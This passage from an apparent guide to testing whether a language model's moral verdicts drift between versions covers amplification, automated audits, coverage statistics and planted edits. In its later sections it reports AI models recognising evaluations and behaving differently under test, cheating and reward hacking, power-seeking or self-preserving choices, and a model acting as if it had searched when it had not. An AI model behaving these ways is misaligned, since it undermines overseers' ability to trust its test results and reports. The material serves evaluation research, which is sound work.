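Suppose a reply must be either "wrong" or "permissible", and A scores "wrong" 5 points higher. The chance of "permissible" is then 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.7%. The update narrows the gap to 4 points, which raises the chance to 1.8%. A tester could ask dozens of times without noticing the change. With α = 3, the amplified gap is 4 + 3 × (4 − 5) = 1, and "permissible" comes up 27% of the time.

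Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. About 1 reply in 10,000 was harmful. With amplification at α = 0.3, the rate was 1 in 30. In another experiment, on OLMo 2 1B, the finished model complied with a harmful request 1% of the time. After 5% of the training run, the model refused all 50,000 times under ordinary sampling, but the amplified model complied in 1 reply out of 25. A developer could use this as an early warning before paying for the rest of the training.

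Amplification has a good null test, since comparing a model with itself gives a difference of zero and leaves the scores unchanged. The differences it exaggerates come from the update, but they include changes in style, and too large an α makes the text incoherent. Nobody will ever use the amplified model, so if it writes that hens don't matter, the tester still has to check whether B ever does so without amplification.

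The method needs both models' scores, which limits it mostly to developers and to models with downloadable parameters. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a related technique that needs even deeper access. It compares the two models' internal activity on a reference text and uses the difference to steer what the altered model writes.

### Auditing one version at a time

Petri, an open-source toolset that Anthropic launched in October 2025, audits a single model through long conversations. Its current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, describes an auditor model that reads a short seed instruction (Petri includes more than 170), invents a user and a situation, and talks to the target model for up to 30 turns. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, including sycophancy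 and generally concerning behaviour.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to keep models from noticing they are being tested. The third version, which followed in May, separates the auditor from the target so that users can adjust each one. An add-on can run the tests with the instructions and software the model would have in real use. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

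The standard dimensions target misconduct, so B would probably get unremarkable scores on all of them if it calmly explained that smaller cages are permissible. But users can write their own seeds and dimensions. A tester could add a seed about a farmer's decision and a dimension for how much weight the model gives to animal suffering, then audit A and B with the same seeds.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compares versions in this way, with 100 seeds for each of 15 kinds of failure. On the scale of overall concern, the original GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82 and a copy fine-tuned on unfiltered conversations averaged 2.95. The paper warns that scores cluster by kind of failure, so the 1,500 pairs of audits are not 1,500 independent observations. The pairs are also less closely matched than in an ordinary paired comparison, because the auditor reacts to each reply and the two conversations soon diverge.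 When an audit turns up a possible difference, the tester has to turn it into a fixed case and run both versions on it.

A published specification can supply the seeds. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's document into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's into 197, and has Petri write scenarios that put pressure on each one. It adds a second search to catch failures in single replies that Petri had missed. Short questions are therefore still needed alongside long audits. This approach can't find drift on subjects the specification has no rule for.

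### A closed loop that ignores the verdict

In *The Moral Consistency Pipeline*, Jamshidi, Wazed Nafi and colleagues (2025) describe a closed loop that writes moral scenarios, collects replies, scores them and adjusts the mix of subjects for the next round, with no dataset or human labels. They ran it on GPT-4-Turbo and DeepSeek with 500 prompts about fairness, privacy, transparency, coercion and alignment. The average scores were 0.79 and 0.81 out of 1, and the researchers conclude that the models' moral reasoning is stable.

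The score combines neutral wording, low toxicity, and how close the reply is in meaning to the prompt, none of which depends on the verdict. If A and B both wrote a polite paragraph about hens, cages and the price of eggs, but A ended with "wrong" and B with "permissible", their scores would be almost identical.

The main results don't show moral stability either. Jamshidi and colleagues found that ethical scores fell as toxicity rose, with a correlation of −0.81, but the ethical score is partly a reward for low toxicity. Part of their evidence for stability over time is that a reply's score didn't correlate with how many seconds the model took to write it, which has no bearing on whether the model would judge the same way next month. A loop of this design could still be useful if it scored how much two versions' verdicts disagree.

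### Verdicts that change during a conversation

Google DeepMind's agents send every prompt to a model with no memory of the last one, so they can't find changes that appear only after a long exchange. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured such changes in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They recorded a model's position, had it debate moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model or read long texts about politics, and then asked again. They also checked whether the model's choice of actions changed. The table gives the share of positions and actions that shifted.

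| Model | Debate, stated position | Debate, action | Reading, stated position | Reading, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

These percentages don't seem to exclude ordinary variation. That variation must have been small for GPT-5's political positions, since only 1.7% of them changed after the model did web research instead of reading. It may have been larger in the debates, because the researchers chose questions on which models tend to disagree, and a model may well change its answers to those anyway. The models are also more than a year old.

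In experiments with one-sided persuasion, stated positions moved within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Removing the sentences most relevant to a political question from a text did not reliably reduce the effect of reading it. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its particular facts. A tester therefore can't rule out a shift by keeping the subject of the question out of the earlier conversation.

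How far a model moves also depends on the opinion it is shown. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas to answer on a seven-point scale and then presented an opposing view. The models closed 30 to 50% of the gap when that view was one or two points from their own, but only 7 to 24% when it was four or more points away. This effect of distance did not appear on a small set of factual questions. Models also gave more weight to a view when the prompt described it as their own earlier answer. An auditor agent should therefore not reveal its hypothesis, because a remark such as "you seemed to think the cages were fine" could produce the verdict the auditor is looking for.

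An update can change how easily a user can shift a model's answer without changing the answer it gives first. Suppose A and B both call the smaller cages "wrong" 90% of the time at the start of a conversation. After the same ten messages from a user who talks about the cost of running a farm, A still does so 80% of the time and B only 40%. Comparing first answers would miss this difference. To detect it, the tester asks the question at the start of one conversation and at the end of another, so that the model can't repeat its earlier answer, and compares how far the rate falls in each version. The tester should fix the user's messages in advance, or the auditor may argue harder with one version than with the other.

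### What a found case proves

If B answers "permissible" to the hen question in 19 of 20 fresh attempts and A does so in 2 of 20, the update has changed the verdict on that case. One reproducible case is enough to refute the claim that nothing changed, regardless of how the agent found it.

The share of such cases in a search doesn't show how common they are among real users' questions, because the agent chooses its questions to find them. Suppose it asks 200 questions and the versions differ on 80, or 40%, mostly because the case about calves led it to ask about rabbits, hens and pigs. If one in 200 moral questions from real users concerns animal suffering, and B has reversed its verdict on all of those and on nothing else, the true rate is 0.5%. Amplification distorts the rate even more directly, and Goodfire warns against using it to measure how common a behaviour is.

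Small changes in an auditor's instructions can also change the score a lot for the same target model. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score on the 10-point scale rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour. Across the pairings, showing the auditor only the abstract of the related benchmark produced most of the same rise. In another pairing, giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

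Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions, and none of their tests concerned contested moral verdicts. Still, if a tester gave the auditor a page on animal ethics before auditing B but not before auditing A, the audits could show drift where there was none. Both audits need the same auditor, instructions and background material. Even then, the score measures only how readily that auditor can bring out the behaviour. Estimating how often users would encounter it requires cases that the search did not choose.

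## Estimating how much has been covered

A search can prove that B has changed its view of the hens, but it can't show how much other drift the tester has missed. Coverage can mean three different things here:

- the share of a grid, or of an embedding space, from which the tester has sampled cases
- the share of likely real use that those cases represent
- the share of the possible kinds of drift that the tests would notice

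Coverage can be high by one measure and low by another. A tester who fills every cell in a grid of workplace dilemmas has covered the whole grid but perhaps only a tenth of what users ask, and has not tested for drift in judgments about animals.

### Counting cells and distances

The grid with an axis for the affected party had 3,600 combinations. If the tester can run 1,000 cases and draws them at random without repeats, they cover 28% of the grid. Most of the empty combinations differ only slightly from one that has a case, so coverage of pairs and triples is more informative than the share of all combinations. The 6 value conflicts and 8 affected parties form 48 pairs, and each pair would get about 21 cases. Adding the 5 domains makes 240 triples, and the draw would probably miss about two of them.

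For cases that don't come from a grid, the tester can estimate coverage with embeddings. One way is to write 500 new cases and count how many lie within a chosen distance of a case already in the test set. If 460 do, the set covers 92% of that sample. K-center selection helps raise that share.

The 92% depends on the chosen distance and on the source of the fresh cases. A generator that never writes about farms won't write fresh cases about them either, so questions from real users give a better estimate. Two cases can also be close in meaning and still get different verdicts. A question about crowding hens into cages may be close to one about crowding commuters into trains, but only the commuters' welfare affects B's verdicts.

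### What a clean sample of real use rules out

Suppose the tester draws 1,000 moral questions at random from real use, puts them to A and B, and finds no change of verdict that persists when they ask again. If the true rate of changed verdicts is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three:

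upper limit ≈ 3 / number of cases

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A limit of 0.3% still allows 30,000 changed verdicts in ten million uses, and all of them could concern hens. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need three million clean cases.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent, that they come from the same mix of questions users will ask, and that the tester would notice every changed verdict. If the tester notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.6%, or 60,000 in ten million.

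Developers can meet the second assumption better than outsiders can, because they have records of real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI takes a user's conversation with an earlier model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and a grader model counts the known kinds. Williams and colleagues argue that this turns most of the coverage problem into two simpler problems, collecting enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to find what is in them.

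They tested the method on four releases of GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4 they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the rates in real use. The forecasts were good at predicting large changes. Among the kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, they had the right direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Forecasts based on prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had caused trouble before were right in only 7. But many rates had hardly changed since the previous release, and assuming no change was about as accurate overall. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, at 1.7 per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2.

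The team set its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, the same upper limit that the rule of three gives after 100,000 clean conversations. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 300 failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%.

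Their categories cover forbidden content and misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tools, so a tester interested in moral verdicts would have to pick out the relevant conversations. If one conversation in 100 raised a moral question, and one in 200 of those concerned animals, a million conversations would include about 50 such cases. That is probably enough to reveal B's reversal, but not a change confined to hens. The sample also left out business customers, programmers who use the model through its developer interface, and conversations with attached files.

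Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. Forecasts based on WildChat, a set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for such old conversations, but they were all with OpenAI's models, and the method might do worse for another company's models.

### Estimating the types not yet seen

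The rule of three applies when a test finds nothing. When it finds many changes, the tester can ask how many further changes would be of a type that has not yet appeared. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It needs only two numbers:

share of further changes that are of unseen types ≈ types seen exactly once / changes seen

In the worked example, 90 of 1,000 verdicts differed between A and B. Suppose the tester sorts those 90 into types, such as "stricter about broken promises" or "ignores an animal's pain", and 12 types appear only once. The estimate is 12/90, or about 13%.

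This works because each of the 90 changes can be treated as if it were the next to arrive after the other 89. Its type would be new to the tester only if none of the other 89 shared it, which is true of 12 of the changes.

The 13% estimate is rough with so few changes. If 6 types appear exactly twice, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 24%. The 13% also doesn't show how many types are missing, since it could consist of one fairly common type or hundreds of rare ones. Anne Chao's 1984 formula estimates the minimum number missing by squaring the number of types seen once and dividing by twice the number of types seen twice. Here that is 144/12, so there are probably at least 12 more types.

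Noise is a particular problem for moral verdicts. A has a noise floor of 6%, so many of the 90 changes may be ordinary flips. These would be scattered over many subjects and would likely look like types that appear once. The tester should ask about all 90 again before sorting them. If 40 changes persist and only 3 types appear once, the estimate falls to 7.5%. The estimate also depends on how finely the tester sorts. Treating hens, calves and rabbits as three types will produce more types with a single member than grouping them all as animals.

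The method assumes that the changes seen so far are a random sample from the same source as the ones still to come, so the estimate covers only what more cases from the same generator would reveal. If the 1,000 cases include no animals, "ignores an animal's pain" can't appear among the 90 changes, and the 13% doesn't include it either.

Software testers use the same method in fuzzing, where one program feeds another huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any cause a fault. In 2018, Marcel Böhme compared fuzzing to an ecologist's search for new species, with each input as a specimen and each path through the program as a species. If 12 paths have each been reached exactly once after a million random inputs, the next input has about a 12 in a million chance of reaching a new path. This estimate can help an engineer decide when to stop.

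Many fuzzers, however, adapt as they run, concentrating on variations of inputs that recently revealed something new. Böhme and colleagues found in 2021 that this can make the usual estimates greatly understate the chance of finding something new. The same problem affects an auditor agent, so a tester shouldn't apply the formula to the cases the agent finds, but could apply it to a random set of cases.

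### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

A clean test can still contain warning signs. Two cases may both have produced the verdict "wrong" on every asking, although the chance of "permissible" was one in a thousand for one and one in a billion for the other. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to forecast what will happen over many more questions than anyone has tested. The method works as follows:

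1. Draw a set of test questions from the same source as the questions in real use.
2. For each question, estimate the probability p that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many replies or by reading the model's own probabilities.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten questions with the highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of questions scoring at least that high.
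5. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of questions expected in real use, and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of the n questions.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. The line implies that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

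For example, suppose the unwanted behaviour is answering "permissible" where A nearly always answers "wrong". Among 1,000 test questions, the highest probability is 1% and the tenth highest is 0.1%. In base-10 logarithms, −log p is 3 for the tenth question and 2 for the top one, so it shrinks by a third when the number of questions rises from 100 to 1,000. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the forecasts are as follows. (This simplified version uses two questions instead of ten.)

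| Questions | −log₁₀ p | Probability for the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.00 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% |
| 1 million | 0.59 | 26% |
| 10 million | 0.40 | 40% |

A behaviour that is unlikely on any particular question can also be likely to appear at least once across many questions. If each of 10,000 questions has a 0.01% chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

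In the main experiments, the researchers forecast how likely four Claude models were to write particular harmful instructions about chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 questions, they predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

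A second set of experiments, closer to moral judgment, tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions from operators. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice under any instruction were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Developers most need a forecast when no instruction in the test set has made such a choice more likely than not. In those cases, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

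Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and real questions come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. The assumption is especially risky for B, whose probability of calling an act "permissible" jumps as soon as the victim is an animal, rather than rising gradually from case to case. If no test question mentions an animal, the ten highest scores reflect some other tendency, and extrapolating from them predicts only more of that tendency. The method is better suited to a weak tendency that is present everywhere, such as slight leniency towards business owners.

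### Planting changes to see what a test detects

None of these estimates shows directly whether the tester would notice a particular kind of drift. To find out, the tester can have a colleague make several copies of A, alter some in known ways, and hand them over without saying which is which. Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing, where they insert small faults into a program and count how many its tests catch. Varying the strength of the changes, as Kaplan did with graded fine-tuning, also shows how large a change must be before a test detects it.

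*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) provides a ready-made dataset of more than 1,200 edits, each of which pairs an action with the usual moral judgment and an unusual replacement. One changes what cheating on an exam illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". Another changes the benefit of funding wildlife conservation from protecting biodiversity to protecting tourism. This is quite close to B's fault, since the verdict on conservation could stay the same while the reasons for it no longer mention the animals. GPT-4 wrote the actions and judgments to fit four schools of ethics, based on duties, consequences, character and caring relationships.

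The researchers used five methods to apply the edits to GPT-2 XL and tested whether each edit still held when they reworded the action ("bending the rules during an exam") or the verb ("showcases" for "demonstrates"). A score of 1 means the edit always took effect.

| Method | How it works | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | retrains one layer of the model | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
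| LoRA | trains a small set of added parameters | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ROME | rewrites parameters linked to the action's wording | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | sends matching questions to a second model | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | puts examples of the edit in the prompt | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

LoRA is clearly the best of these methods for editing a model's morals, but the other methods' failures are useful for testing a drift test. An edit made with ROME usually disappears when the action is reworded, so it imitates erratic drift, which a paraphrase check should catch. The same edit made with LoRA mostly survives rewording, so it more closely resembles consistent drift. A tester could plant each judgment with both methods.

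The dataset has limits. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and only a small extra experiment with ROME used a newer model, Llama 2. The edits change which word completes a sentence, so the tester would have to rewrite them as cases with verdicts. The edits seemed to have almost no effect on neighbouring actions, but Ripa and Davies warn that their measure of this was limited. Side effects matter because a test may detect them and miss the planted change, as Google DeepMind's diffing agents did with the model trained to assume that users are women.

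In an invented example, a colleague prepares 40 copies of A. Ten judge lying more leniently in about half of the possible wordings, ten ignore animal suffering in every wording, ten excuse broken promises to the dead, and ten are unaltered. The tester scores each method by running it on every copy and counting the copies it flags.

| Planted change (invented figures) | Consistency checks | Paired comparison on generated cases | Automated search | At least one method |
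|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic leniency about lying | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Consistent indifference to animals | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Excuses for broken promises to the dead | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| None | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The consistency checks flagged one of the ten copies that ignore animals, but they also flagged one unaltered copy, so this is no evidence that they can detect the change. The paired comparison found all ten because its grid had an axis for the affected party. It nearly always missed the change involving promises to the dead because that axis had no category for the dead. Using all the methods together finds more changes but also raises more false alarms.

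Overall, the paired comparison caught 19 of the 30 altered copies, or 63%. That figure has little meaning on its own, because it would have been higher if the colleague had planted more changes about animals and fewer about the dead. The separate rows are more useful, though each covers only ten copies. A result of 10 of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate of 74%, and a result of 4 of 10 is compatible with anything from 12% to 74%.

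The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to think of the changes to plant. If the same person designs the tests and the planted changes, both will probably leave out the same subjects. Past accidents are a useful supplement because nobody designed them. Williams and colleagues tried their audit on one they call calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The audit would have found this habit before release. As they acknowledge, though, this is one fairly common behaviour, so it is limited evidence that the audit would find others.

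### Models that recognise the test

All these estimates assume that the model behaves in a test as it would in real use. Current models often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on the institute's pre-release testing in December 2026. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

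Models are also good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They measured how often a model ranked a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

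Ordinary evaluations are even easier to recognise than those scores suggest. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own records, it labelled 98.9 to 100% of those from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. A list of moral dilemmas that all end with "permissible or wrong?" would probably be just as easy to recognise as a test.

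Suppose a moral test is as easy to recognise as the least obvious of those evaluations, which was recognised 98.9% of the time. The model would then mistake only 11 of 1,000 test cases for real use. In the worst case, it gives its old verdicts whenever it recognises a test, so only those 11 cases are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If none of the 11 shows a changed verdict, the upper limit on the rate of changed verdicts is 24%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 cases counted. This assumption is extreme because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and recognising a test may not change its answer.

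The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests understated how safe they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score, but telling it the purpose of the test did. Correct and incorrect purposes moved the score in opposite directions.

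*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a different result from an informal experiment on Claude Fable 5.2. Adding one line that told the model its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The previous version's rate hardly moved (57% to 53%). The author calls the work very tentative. This result may be compatible with the earlier one, because the added line gave the model a hint about what the test measured as well as telling it that it was being tested.

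Anthropic used readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity to link the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company says almost nothing about how much the choices changed or in which direction. A general awareness score wouldn't settle this either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that in experiments on 37 open models, only one of 15 correlations between measures of awareness was significant.

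These studies concern cheating, safety and tool use, so they don't show how much recognising a test affects contested moral verdicts. A tester should still allow for the effect, particularly when comparing versions. If A and B recognise the test equally often and react in the same way, much of the effect cancels out. But newer models tend to be better at recognising tests, so B might differ from A only because it more often recognises the test and behaves better than usual. This could also hide a real change between the two versions.

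The best available remedy is to replay real conversations. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same rate as for real use. A tester without such records can put each case in two forms, once as a dilemma with a choice of verdicts and once inside an ordinary request, such as a farmer asking for help with a budget that includes smaller cages. If version A objects to the cages in both forms, but version B condemns them in the dilemma and helps with the budget without comment, dilemmas alone would miss the change. The tester has to run both versions in both forms because changing the format can itself alter the answers.

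### Which method suits which kind of drift

The table below rates the methods against five kinds of drift. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence so far, not measured rates. Testing the methods on a set of planted changes would check the ratings for a particular model. One change can belong to several columns. For example, B's indifference to animals is both consistent and confined to one subject, so a method has to handle both properties to find it.

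| Method | Erratic | Confined to one subject | Consistent | Rare | Hidden during tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Good | Fair, if the change is incomplete and the tester scores subjects separately | None | Poor | Poor |
| Paired comparison on generated cases | Good, with repeated askings | Good, if the grid includes the subject | Good | Poor, unless the grid happens to include the right cases | Poor |
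| Automated search using both versions | Fair, since it can look like noise | Good if directed to the subject, otherwise poor | Good | Fair, and better with amplification | Poor |
| Paired comparison on replayed real conversations | Good, with repeated askings | Poor for subjects that users seldom raise | Good | Poor for changes rarer than about 3 divided by the number of conversations | Fair, and the best of the four |

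## Deciding what a detected change means

Before anyone debates whether the changed verdicts mean that B's morals have got worse, the tester has to rule out duller explanations. In the worked example, suppose again that 40 of the 90 changes persist when the tester asks many more times. The 90 might then sort like this:

| Explanation | How to check | Changes (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Ask both versions again | 50 |
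| Faulty test | Read the case and the full replies | 3 |
| Reasonable response to a real difference | Look for a fact that only one version knew or noticed | 6 |
| Ambiguity in the developer's principles | State each reading in the prompt and ask again | 7 |
| Change of values | Nothing above explains it | 24 |

The last row holds whatever the others fail to explain, so careless checking makes drift look worse than it is.

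A change that persists can still come from a faulty test. When two versions of a model read the same text, a bad rewording is less of a worry than a fault in collecting the answers. For example, the model that records the answers might record "I can't call this wrong" as "wrong".

In a consistency check, a "real difference" is a difference between the two cases, such as the hens already being ill in one of them. In a comparison of model versions, it has to be a difference in the information each version has or takes into account. For example, B's training data may be more recent and include a new law against the cages. If A gives the same verdict as B once the prompt mentions the law, the change was in information. Some of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed sort errors similarly, into misread facts, misapplied principles, and right principles given the wrong weight. The last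 kind of error looks most like a change of values.

Written principles often allow more than one verdict. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, explains that "good values" does not mean a fixed set of correct values, and it mostly describes factors to weigh. A commentary in Lawfare objects that this leaves the weighing to Claude. Suppose the developer of A and B has written "consider everyone an action affects". A's verdicts fit a reading of "everyone" that includes hens, while B's fit one that covers only people. If A and B agree whenever the prompt specifies a reading, the ambiguity may explain the change, and the developer should pick a reading and write it down. Such agreement doesn't prove that ambiguity was the cause, because a model may follow any reading it is given.

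### Judging reasons as well as verdicts

That leaves 24 changes of values with no settled verdicts to check them against. Reasonable people can disagree about such cases, so Snoswell and colleagues would ask whether the model is reasonable rather than whether its verdicts match. They consider a model reasonable if its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can give adequate reasons for them, it treats similar situations alike, and its mistakes are understandable. People can predict and cooperate with such a model without sharing all its views.

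This approach suits drift testing because the same verdict can rest on different reasons. One model might allow the smaller cages because cheap eggs help poor families and the added distress is slight, while another might allow them on the grounds that hens don't matter. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found a milder mismatch between models' reasons and people's. Models often described everyday wrongs as disrespect or overstepped boundaries, while people were more likely to mention trust, truthfulness or promises.

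A model's reasons can also be scored without specifying a correct verdict. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by experts. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, models met 77.5% of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those on logical reasoning. For the hens, one criterion might be that the reply considers their distress, but a reply can mention distress without giving it weight. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) uses test items in which both possible replies acknowledge the animals and then reach opposite conclusions.

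The obvious objection to Snoswell and colleagues is that one can find a plausible reason for either verdict. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot replies, then sometimes presented the rejected reply as their choice and asked them to explain it. They noticed only 9% of the swaps, and many praised the reply they had rejected. In earlier research on moral attitudes, people noticed a third to a half of the swaps. Wu also told fifteen models, calmly and falsely, that they had preferred the other reply. Nine almost never accepted this, but the other six accepted it 4 to 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when it had originally given its choice without reasons, though most of the models showed no significant increase.

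Sophisticated moral language does not guarantee sound judgment. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, had 13 models respond to six classic dilemmas and sorted the responses by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. The two highest stages, which appeal to abstract principles, accounted for 86% of responses, compared with roughly 20% for people. In most models the reasoning and the chosen action broadly matched, but some combined high-stage reasoning with choices more typical of a lower stage. Kohlberg's stages describe a style of argument that can support either verdict, so a high stage is weak evidence that the verdict is sound. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *Nature*, use the term "facsimile problem" for the general difficulty that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it.

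### Checking whether a reason does any work

Snoswell and colleagues anticipate this reply. They want the verdict to really depend on the justification given for it, and report that none of the papers they surveyed tested for that. A tester can check this by changing the fact given as the reason. If B allows the cages because the saving helps poor shoppers, the tester can rewrite the case so that the farmer keeps the money. If the verdict depended on helping the shoppers, it should at least become less certain.

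*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) tries this on factual material, mostly dates of birth and death, parentage and director credits. It repairs the fault a model has cited and asks again. The paper warns that the answer may change for other reasons, because an edit draws attention to the passage and can make the text read oddly. Among the third of items whose fluency changed least, one of two effects was no longer statistically significant. A moral test therefore needs a neutral edit as a control here too, such as changing the farm's location.

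The reasons a model gives can also depend on when it gives them and who seems to be asking. MINT Lab describes research on more than 50 models, which relied more on duties when reasoning before a verdict and more on consequences when explaining it afterwards. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models adapt their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. A tester should therefore ask both versions for reasons at the same point relative to the verdict, writing as the same person.

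### Fit with settled judgments

A reason can influence a judgment and still be a bad reason. The usual philosophical method for assessing it is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgments about cases, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises whichever seem weaker until the judgments and principles agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls wanted to start from "considered" judgments, made by people who are informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the result, which would exclude the judgments of a manager who needs to release B by Friday.

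B's verdicts fit the principle that only human interests count. Reviewers can test this principle against a settled judgment, such as the judgment that it is wrong to set fire to a stray cat that nobody owns, even if nobody finds out. The principle implies that burning the cat is fine, and nearly everyone would sooner give up the principle than the judgment. Someone might plausibly revise the principle to "pets and strays count, but farmed animals don't", since the models in *Speciesism in AI* often rationalised harm to farmed animals while refusing to rationalise harm to other animals.

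The narrower principle needs its own defence. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, required support for a principle to be partly independent of the judgments it is meant to explain. "Farmed animals don't count, because farming them is acceptable" fails that requirement. Evidence that hens feel much less than cats would meet it, but only strong evidence could justify giving hens no weight at all.

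Rawls called even firm convictions "provisional fixed points", so reviewers may also revise the anchor set. But one objection to reflective equilibrium is that its standard can drift as people change their minds, and reviewers who revised an anchor whenever a new version contradicted it would approve every update. They should therefore be able to justify a revision without mentioning B's verdict. Reading order also matters, since one study found that professional philosophers were vulnerable to order and framing effects even on topics they knew well. It makes sense to show half the reviewers A's reply first and the other half B's, without telling any of them which version is newer.

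### Reviewers who disagree with one another

Two careful people can reach different equilibria. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests tracing whether they diverged in their first judgments, their later revisions, or the principles they considered. In his later work, Rawls looked for conclusions that people with different outlooks could each support for their own reasons. A panel on the hens case might include a poultry farmer, an animal-welfare campaigner, someone who struggles to afford food, and people from several cultures.

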